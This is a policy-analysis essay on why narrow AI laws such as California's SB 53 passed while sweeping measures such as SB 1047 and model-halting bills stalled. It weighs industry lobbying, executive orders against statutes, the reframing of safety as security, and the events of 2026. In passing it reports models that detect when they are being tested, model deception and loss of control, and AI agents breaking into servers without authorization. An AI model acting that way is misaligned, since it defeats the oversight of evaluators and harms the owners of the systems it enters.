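Newsom's worries about the AI industry fit his veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53 better than his stated objection to regulating models by size. He noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and warned against curtailing innovation. SB 53 also selects models by computing power, reserves its heaviest duties for the largest companies and does not distinguish between risky and harmless uses, but it requires much less of the companies. This explanation is an inference from his decisions, and he never said that he would have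 signed SB 1047 without the shutdown duty.

### The expert report

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a working group. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), was published in June 2025 and takes no position on any bill. It favors a "trust but verify" approach. Because companies know most about their own models, it argues, the state should make them disclose what they know and let outsiders check it.

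The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described an "evidence dilemma". If a government acts early, it may impose rules that turn out to be useless, but if it waits for proof, the harm may arrive first. Bommasani and colleagues suggest easing this dilemma by adopting policies that produce evidence, such as disclosure, access for outside testers, whistleblower protection and reports of harmful events. They cite the tobacco industry as a warning, because its companies suppressed research on the harm their products did. None of their report's eight principles calls for a power to halt a model.

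This let legislators present a narrow measure, such as a reporting law, as the sensible first step, when in 2024 it might have looked like a weak substitute for regulation. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report may have given Wiener the "green light" to add its findings to SB 53, which he did the following month. The working group had recommended mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, and SB 53 includes both.

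Legislators did not follow all of the experts' advice. They dropped outside audits, although the report had stressed independent checks. They also tied the heavier duties to revenue, although the report had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, citing DeepSeek, a small Chinese firm with an influential model. Both choices eased the burden on some developers. If the report had been the main influence on the law, it should have pushed the text towards audits.

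### Who changed sides, and what else changed

Newsom's change of position mattered most, but others changed theirs too. In August 2024 Anthropic had told him that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, though it said it was not certain. A year later Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 outright, praising it for using disclosure instead of the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who had opposed SB 1047, praised SB 53 for its "respect for technical reality", according to AINews' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*.

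Supporters of stronger powers accepted weaker measures. The committee lists the Center for AI Policy, which had drafted presidential powers to impose a moratorium, among SB 53's supporters. The advocacy groups Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. In California a sponsor is an outside group that promotes a bill and often helps to write it, so campaigners had a more direct role in SB 53 than its findings suggest.

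The main trade associations (the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association) still opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it further. The Senate passed the bill 29 to 8 and the Assembly passed it 45 to 7, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

Between the two decisions, the models improved and the evidence that they were dangerous grew stronger. Bommasani and colleagues cite a test on which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, Google's finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks, and signs that models could often tell when they were being tested. This evidence may help explain why Newsom signed a law at all, but it cannot explain why the law was weaker, since stronger evidence of danger should have favoured the tougher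 bill.

Federal policy also changed. In his veto message, Newsom had cited guidance the US AI Safety Institute was writing. By the time he signed SB 53, Trump had revoked Biden's order, the institute had a new name and a narrower role, and the Senate had rejected the moratorium on state laws. In his signing statement, quoted by FPF, Newsom recommended the law as a model for other states "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

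The two bills differ in so many ways that it is impossible to tell from comparing them which deletion won Newsom's signature. He might have accepted a shutdown duty without the audits, or audits without the new board. The comparison also covers only one governor's decisions. The legislature passed the sweeping bill, and a different governor might have signed it.

### Cost to companies and their lobbying

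If cost to companies explains which proposals were adopted, expensive measures should fail, cheap ones should pass, and drafts should get weaker as companies object.

The last of these explanations fits very well. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says legislators narrowed SB 53 to address the opposition's concerns, and it lists many changes. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so an outside tester who finds a danger is not covered. They also dropped a proposed power for the attorney general to adjust which developers the law covered. They made these changes even though the bill no longer included a kill switch. At the federal level, Trump shortened the review period in his order on frontier models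 after the industry objected.

The other two predictions fit the evidence less well. The trade associations asked for companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, but Newsom signed SB 53 without that provision. A British reporting duty would cost developers very little, particularly those that already have to report in California, but Britain still has none. Congress passed nothing, even though the leaders of some of the largest AI companies were themselves calling for slower development in September 2026, as Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported.

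So lobbying explains how weak a measure ends up much better than it explains whether a government adopts it. Lobbying may still have stopped some proposals before anyone wrote them down, which a comparison of texts would not show.

### How clearly somebody can write the trigger

Legislators can defend a threshold or deadline, such as "10^26 operations" or "within 15 days", more easily than "an unacceptable danger", and companies can tell whether they have complied. If these advantages matter, measures with clear triggers should pass more often. The best example is New York's RAISE Act, which took effect only with a tighter definition of an incident, after Governor Hochul objected to vague obligations.

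Clear triggers do not seem to explain which measures lasted. Biden's order had one of the clearest triggers anyone has written, yet it lasted fifteen months. Newsom attacked SB 1047 because its threshold was a number. SB 53's vague clause on deception that shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk" survived every round of amendments.

The visible effect of clear wording has been that legislators copy it. Later laws and bills reuse SB 53's figures for catastrophic harm. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that early choices in AI policy could last, as early design choices for the internet did long after people knew their risks. Legislators copy the faults too, as New York did with the requirement of an injury.

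### Orders, statutes and changes of government

Trump's return to office explains the main failure among the narrow measures in the table better than anything about the measure itself. If so, we would expect executive orders to be revoked when the other party wins, and statutes to survive because only a legislature can repeal them.

Biden's reporting duty and his 2024 memorandum are no longer in effect. SB 53 is still in force, despite an executive order that set up a task force to sue over state AI laws. Statutes can change too, as when Colorado's legislature rewrote the state's AI law in 2026, but that required a vote.

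The access agreements with CAISI rest on the companies' consent rather than on an order or statute. They still outlasted the change of president.

Elections on their own predict much less. Britain still had no law after its government changed in 2024, while California reached a different decision under the same governor. US federal policy also changed without a change of government. According to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), officials drafted the June 2026 order because models such as Anthropic's Mythos had proved able to find serious software flaws.

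The difference between orders and statutes explains which measures last, but not why narrow measures fared better than sweeping ones. A president could put a moratorium in an order, and Congress could put a reporting form in a statute.

### Whether an agency already existed

A proposal should be easier to adopt if existing officials can carry it out. SB 1047 would have needed a new Board of Frontier Models, while SB 53 sends reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which already had a budget and a duty to deal with disasters. The June 2026 halt is an even better example, because the Commerce Department already had a licensing bureau and an export control statute, so it could take two models off the market while Congress was still discussing drafts.

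This last case is an exception to the usual pattern, since the only halt that a government is known to have imposed on a frontier model was sweeping. Perhaps governments find it easier to use sweeping powers that an old statute already grants than to get legislators to vote for new ones.

Britain is the main counterexample because it has not required incident reporting, even though AISI or the National Cyber Security Centre could receive a report tomorrow. The AI bill that might have included the requirement never appeared, and even a narrow measure needs a bill. Once the cyber bill was available, ministers added an AI clause to it, but they chose inspection rather than a duty to report.

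### From safety to security

In 2025 the US and UK AI safety institutes both dropped "safety" from their names. If the new language helped measures get adopted, those presented as protection against hackers, weapons and foreign rivals should have advanced, while those about losing control of a model should have stalled.

At national level, the June order measures only cyber ability, Gold Eagle handles software flaws, and the British inspection power is an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. Pillsbury (2026), commenting on the June order, observed that the federal government was increasingly treating advanced AI as a matter of cybersecurity and national security. Describing AI this way has practical advantages, because security agencies have money and can work in secret, and few politicians want to vote against them.

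The states are the exception. California's SB 53 covers loss of control and deception by a model, and New York copied both provisions. The White House Accord of September 2026 also covers models that enter systems without authorization, although by then the summer's break-ins had made controlling models a security problem.

Security language seems to have affected what governments looked for more than how much power they took. A measure can count as narrow on all four questions and still miss the emergency that the think tanks worried about most.

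### Shocks

John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a new law becomes possible when a recognised problem, a ready-made proposal and favourable politics coincide, usually briefly. Thomas Birkland found in *After Disaster* (1997) that sudden events such as earthquakes and oil spills drew attention quickly, but that policy changed more where an organised community already had solutions to offer. This work suggests that legislators would respond to an AI incident within days with bills that reuse existing drafts, but that these would become law only if the politics were also favourable.

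The first two happened in July 2026. Two bills on halting AI followed within days of OpenAI's disclosure, and one of them reused a draft from June.

September was a better test of the third. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Four days later, AI-related stocks fell around the world. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had pressed their leaders to hold a vote on the two senators' own bill. ARI and allied campaigners, ranging from Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to senators calling for a strong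 response to the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers' accounts.

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by September 16 the window for acting before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". Their report that the talks had stalled came out on September 29, nineteen days after the hopeful one.

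That same day Trump published the White House Accord. British ministers proposed their inspection clause in October, and California's officials recommended shutdown orders in November. An executive can respond to a shock in weeks if it settles for a voluntary pact, a proposal or a recommendation. Legislatures take longer, so five months may be too short to judge them. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress took seventeen months to enact the Oil Pollution Act, even though it had been debating the subject for more than a decade.

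Kingdon's account is easy to fit to events afterwards, because one can always say that the politics was wrong when nothing passed. It also doesn't explain the most successful measures. California's legislature passed SB 53 and New York's passed the RAISE Act in 2025, before AI agents had broken into anyone's servers. Narrow laws therefore didn't need a shock, but sweeping ones may, since the halting bills with the most support all came after the start of summer 2026.

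### Did the laws ask for anything new?

A less flattering reading is that narrow measures passed because they called for what companies were already doing. If so, SB 53 passed because it changed little, and its adoption is weak evidence that governments were preparing for emergencies.

Anthropic's own statements support this. The company wrote in its endorsement that SB 53 would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the same point about safety testing in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Edwards (2025), in *California's newly signed AI law*, argued that the law gave the big technology companies exactly what they wanted, because it required them to disclose their safety practices but not to test anything. The deletions from the bill also fit this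 explanation. The bill kept the duties to publish safety frameworks and reports on models, which leading developers already did, and dropped yearly audits by outsiders with legal standing, which they did not have.

The explanation that measures survived when they required little new of companies does not fit every case. Companies had not been sending incident reports to a state emergency office or facing fines for failing to. Trade associations also kept fighting a law that supposedly required nothing new of their members. And the federal training reports mostly covered information that developers already had, but the reporting requirement did not last.

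The stronger reply is that a legal duty matters when a company wants to stop its safety and disclosure work. Anthropic argued that without the law, developers with increasingly powerful models would have growing reasons to cut back that work in order to compete. AINews notes that companies' voluntary reports sometimes came late.

Suppose a developer has promised in its framework to test whether each new model could help with biological weapons, and a rival is about to release something better. Before SB 53, the developer could quietly skip the test. Now it faces a fine of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. It can still change the framework, because the law does not specify which tests a framework must contain, but it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30days. The public can therefore see when a developer weakens its framework, but the law does not prevent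 it from doing so. The fine is also small for a company that might lose a market by waiting.

The reply is right in principle, but it is hard to say how much this matters in practice. California is not known to have fined anyone under SB 53, and it used older laws when it sued OpenAI. Nobody has yet seen a developer keep a promise because SB 53 made it too costly to break.

### Are sweeping powers coming back in a narrower form?

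The two halting bills of July 2026 are much more modest than the emergency powers the Center for AI Policy proposed in 2024, because they target individual models instead of the whole industry and put more limits on officials. In October, Anthropic, a leading developer, offered Congress a still narrower draft. It would leave halts to a judge, as SB 1047, vetoed two years earlier, would have done.

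Up to October, the answer is mostly yes. The sponsors kept the power to stop a model but gave up much of the discretion, which had been the easiest part to attack.

Proposals became broader in November. The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and California's recommendations all reach beyond emergencies, into how companies develop or release models in normal times. They are closer to the 2024 proposals than to the July bills, and in some respects they go further. After a summer of break-ins, and with a new House majority on the way, some legislators evidently no longer felt they had to keep their proposals modest.

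The next Congress will test more clearly than the last one whether breadth is what holds halting powers back. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects members who want heavy regulation to face a president who prefers a light touch and can veto their bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. If breadth is the obstacle, a bill like the Kill Switch Act should pass under those conditions and the SAFE AI Act should not. If both fail while a reporting bill passes, the obstacle is the power to stop a product, however carefully drafted.
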